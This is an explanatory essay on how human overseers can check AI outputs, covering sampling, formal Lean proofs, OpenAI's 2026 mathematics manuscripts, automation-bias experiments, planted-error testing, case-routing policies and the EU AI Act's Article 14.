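An overseer who can't judge a whole output may still check part of it, or check it indirectly. For example, she could read a sample of its steps. Sampling works well for estimating how common errors are, but much less well for checking an argument in which every step has to be right. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and she checks 20 at random. If 20 steps are wrong, she has an 89% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, her chance is 10%, even though that one error may ruin the proof.

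She could also have someone else, or another model, do the work again. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and, when wrong, are equally likely to give any of four wrong answers. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If both make the same mistake on, say, 15% of questions, this falls to 83%, barely better than one model alone. She can check whether two answers match without any expertise, but she needs some reason to think the models make different mistakes.

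Tests with known answers let an overseer measure a model's error rate before she uses it on questions she can't judge. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematical problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI later said that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong.

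Even if exactly five were right, ten problems are too few to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 80%. A good score also applies to new questions only if they resemble the test questions, and problems that people have already solved may be easier than unsolved ones.

### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales turned to this method after proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to stack spheres. His proof ran to hundreds of pages and included extensive computer calculations, and referees spent years on it but could not certify all of it.

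Mathematicians now often use Lean, a programming language in which a statement acts as a specification and a proof is a program that must meet it. If Lean accepts the program, and the program contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules and the definitions used in the statement. The overseer doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author.

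She still needs to know that the formal statement means what its author claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. If the person translating it forgot to require the second number to be prime, the formal version would state only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Such mistakes are familiar enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of open problems written in Lean, invites volunteers to correct "misformalisations".

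A Lean proof can also be valid when the written proof it was translated from is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but this check did not reveal the mistake in the written proof.

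They found differences of this kind in a much bigger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires a bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code requires a bound on *m* + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker result than the paper claims at that point, because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different estimates.

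Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can rely on the code once experts have confirmed the statement, but anyone who wants to use an estimate from the middle of the paper has to check it separately.

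Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular statement.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

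OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and a citation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the problems, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit.

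The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection carefully in a day. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without Lean proofs.

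A reader may have far less to check for the formalised results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's main library. A specialist could compare those nine lines with the claim in much less time than refereeing the paper would take. But Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

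Without a formal proof, one result can also depend on others that nobody has checked. The collection includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a referee who found no fault in the 62 pages would still not know whether the theorem was true.

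More time wouldn't help every reader. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't judge the proof would also struggle to judge whether ChatGPT was right.

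Lean also does not check how a result was produced. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model, but they would have to run the model again to test what it can do on its own.

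On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, outside mathematicians can't check the claim, however much time or knowledge they have.

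## Which measures make checking follow risk?

Overseers cannot detect some errors, but most could catch more of the errors they are able to recognise. Employers, designers and lawmakers have tried several measures to get them to do so, but many of these make people check everything more, including outputs that are almost certainly right. An overseer would do better to spend most of her checking where errors are likely, serious and possible for her to detect.

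### Showing people how a system fails

Warnings alone do little. Skitka told her students the aid could give wrong instructions, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check more after seeing a system fail. They had 24 people run a process control simulation with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give false diagnoses during training.

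People who had seen false diagnoses in training opened more of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, though some of their checks were still incomplete. But when the aid reported no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than people who hadn't seen false diagnoses.

In a follow-up study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reversed the type of failure. Twenty-three engineering students ran the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. During training, the diagnostic aid failed to report two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. In a 100-minute test straight afterwards, the aid handled most faults correctly but failed to report two and misdiagnosed the last fault.

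| | Only told about failures | Saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened, of those needed to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training made people check for faults the aid might have missed about a third more often, but it did not make them verify its diagnoses more carefully. Trust followed the performance of each function, as Lee and See wanted. A trainer therefore has to include every type of failure that matters, since people may go on trusting any function they haven't seen fail.

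The untrained group caught up after one real failure, so experience on the job can have the same effect as training if the overseer finds out about the failure and its consequences are tolerable. The groups were small, and the percentages for the first unreported fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The test also came right after the training, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of work with a system that rarely fails.

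More checking wouldn't have prevented every error, because about a fifth of the people who followed the false diagnosis had already opened all the readings that proved it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that some people follow wrong advice because they discount or overlook information they have checked.

### Making people think before they accept

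Some designers have tried to make people think by changing when they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that stop people from accepting a suggestion straight away. One showed the AI's suggestion only when people asked for it, another had people give their own answer first, and the third made them wait. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in each meal.

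People who used these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

A delay on every output takes time even when the output is safe. An overseer who waits 30 seconds for each of 200 outputs would wait an hour and 40 minutes in total. A designer could save much of that time by adding the delay only where the system is uncertain or an error would be serious.

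Later experiments are less encouraging. When Holstein and colleagues paid people to solve images themselves, participants accepted far fewer of the AI's suggestions outright, but their overall accuracy barely changed. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's answer but still did no better than the model.

Extra steps can make checking worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They could accept each value or flag it as wrong, and some also had to correct any value they flagged. This requirement made people more likely to accept wrong values, because accepting a value took less work than flagging and correcting it. Requiring reviewers to justify rejections but not approvals creates the same problem.

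### Holding people accountable

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer whose employer judges her on how many outputs she clears has no such reason to look for errors.

Other evidence on accountability is mixed. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less bias among people who felt accountable. Mosier and colleagues found the same among airline pilots, but making the pilots more accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the flight.

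Accountability may also help people adjust to an unreliable system. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The accountable students may have checked the worse aid more, but this result is about errors, not checking. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students.

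Telling people that they are accountable takes almost no effort, but judging whether they deserve praise or blame takes much more, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a bonus and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Shaw and Nave could offer these because they had planted the wrong answers themselves, and an employer can also plant wrong answers for this purpose.

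### Planting errors

For more than two decades, airports have tested screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when she sees a threat. If the threat was fictional, the software notifies her and removes it so that she can inspect the real contents. It also notifies her if she misses one, and it records both hits and misses.

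These records show how often a person catches errors, which a log of approvals cannot. Suppose an employer plants errors in 40 of 2,000 outputs, and the overseer checks all 2,000 and catches 30 of the planted errors. Her estimated detection rate is 75%. If she also finds nine real errors, there were probably about 12, since nine is 75% of 12. The system's real error rate is then about 0.6%.

If a check costs $5 and catches 75% of errors, and a missed error costs $500, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5 / (0.75 × 500), or 1.33%. At an error rate of 0.6%, the overseer could reasonably check less. So planted errors can show that people are checking too much as well as too little.

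The estimate is still rough, because catching 30 of 40 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 60% to 86%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A fictional gun may stand out because its edges look artificial, and a citation to an obviously invented court is easier to catch than a real case that doesn't support the argument. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the employer will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate how many real errors got through.

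Planted errors can also keep people alert. In the example, they raise the share of outputs with an error from 0.6% to 2.6%, so the overseer finds something more often. In the baggage-screening experiment, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Wolfe and colleagues later tested several remedies (*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, 2007). Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again.

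Because targets were rare, people had become less willing to report one, but no less able to tell targets from harmless objects. The practice made them more willing again, but someone who reports more targets will also raise more false alarms. A false alarm means searching a harmless bag at an airport, or sending back a good change in code review. An employer should therefore record how often reviewers reject correct work as well as how many planted errors they catch.

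An X-ray takes seconds to inspect, but a legal brief may take an hour, so checking 40 extra briefs with planted errors would take a working week. Planting the errors in work that the overseer is already going to check takes less of her time, but someone then has to remove every error she misses before the work goes out, which in the example would be ten. Making a realistic error may also require a specialist. And since Bahner and colleagues' students became more watchful only about the function that had failed, reviewers may get better at finding only the types of error that the employer plants.

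### Choosing which cases people see

Another way to make human effort follow risk is to choose which cases reach a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance to win $20.

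For each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true, generated by GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the known answers, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

The method depends on one function, *V(x)*, the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability of *x*. Someone who follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *V(x)* is higher than that, a person should decide, and if it is lower, the AI should.

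When the AI displayed a probability of 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. At 81%, following the AI would have been right 81% of the time, but participants in a later test were right only 78% of the time. People did better than the AI when the probability was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever rule decides which cases reach them. If so, an employer can measure *V(x)* once and predict how well many policies would work without testing each one. They tested such predictions in a second experiment in September 2024, in which 2,000 new participants worked under five policies.

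| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of true statements among those they get | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
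| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The assumption isn't exactly right, partly because statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for people too, but it was accurate enough to rank the policies.

The method recommends the first policy in the table. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut human time by 55% compared with showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide every case. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so the people added 1.6 points. Nearly all of this came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

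The results also complicate the usual worry about automation bias. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This was a sensible way to divide their effort, since errors are rarer where the AI is confident. But even though they looked less closely, they still overruled the AI too often. They put too much weight on their own information, though they weighted the AI's about right. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

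A warning not to trust the AI would therefore have addressed the wrong problem and might have lowered accuracy. Other overseers may need different advice. An earlier study co-authored by Agarwal and Moehring found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own judgement. An employer needs to know which mistake its reviewers make before it trains them.

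The recommended policy treats every error as equally harmful. If wrongly calling a statement true did ten times as much harm as wrongly calling one false, the boundaries would move. The method allows for this, but the employer has to specify how harmful each kind of error is. Higher stakes alone don't justify sending a case to a person, because people may make more errors than the AI on such cases, and their errors also do more harm when the stakes are higher.

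The overseer also doesn't see the automated cases, so won't notice if the AI's probabilities stop being accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the probabilities, but this requires new cases with known answers. Checking a random share of the automated cases would supply some of these.

As models improve, people have less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues used their original measurements of people to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. The model alone was 86.4% accurate. If it decided the statements it was confident about and people handled the other 13.9%, accuracy would rise to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

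The researchers haven't tested these predictions on people. The answer key is also imperfect. They attributed 12 of the 20 apparent model errors they examined to a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. But if the pattern holds, a rule that gives people the final decision on everything would make this kind of work less accurate.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* lists systems for hiring, law enforcement and health care in this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

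The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

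For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because second inspectors in Cymek's experiments searched less when they could see what the first had marked.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, for some systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI that is part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

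The experiments support some parts of Article 14 more than others. An overseer needs the power to reject an output, and knowing how a particular system fails helps her decide where to look. The evidence for teaching overseers about automation bias is weaker, because doing so reduced only one of the two kinds of error made by the students in Skitka's experiment. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply every control it lists without knowing whether the people using them find errors.

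### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most people cannot do what these policies ask. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they sometimes override an algorithm in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair.

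Green's second objection is that oversight makes a flawed system seem safe when everyone wrongly assumes the oversight works. By pointing to the official who has the final say, an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

In-Mind reports evidence for both parts of the argument. People have trouble distinguishing accurate from inaccurate outputs, especially as systems improve, and a person working with an AI rarely does better than the AI alone. Yet many studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did nothing to improve it. In-Mind calls the way the AI Act mandates oversight "at best, empirically naïve".

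But people sometimes catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records. Many of the people in the experiments had little information beyond the case in front of them and the AI's advice.

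In-Mind lists other reasons to keep a person involved. She may be able to explain a decision, consider unusual circumstances or hear an appeal. Testing how many errors she catches won't measure these benefits, which depend on her having real authority and understanding.

### Testing the overseers

Whether oversight reduces errors is something an organisation can measure. In-Mind imagines an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly. Out of 100 diagnoses, 10 are wrong. Suppose the doctor who reviews them catches a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. If both mistakes do equal harm, her review helps only when

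10 × d > 90 × f

She therefore has to catch wrong diagnoses at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones. In Irons and colleagues' study, people with the full article caught about 74% of wrong answers and rejected about 9% of right ones. At those rates, she would catch 7.4 wrong diagnoses and reject 8.1 right ones, so patients would be slightly better off without her check. If the AI were wrong 30% of the time, as in that study, she would catch about 22 and reject about six.

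So a reviewer who helps while a system is poor can do more harm than good once the system improves, even if she is as good at her job as before. This depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with an unnecessary second look. If it does ten times as much, her review is still well worth having at the lower error rate.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight will work, and submit both to public review. A hospital could meet the second requirement by running a trial with errors planted among the system's diagnoses, then reporting how many errors its doctors caught and how many correct diagnoses they rejected. It would have to repeat the trial after major updates.

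Such a test would put the burden on the organisation that chose the system. If the doctors failed, the hospital could give them more time or better information, or send them only the cases where they do better than the AI. If none of that worked and the AI wasn't safe enough to use alone, the hospital shouldn't use it.
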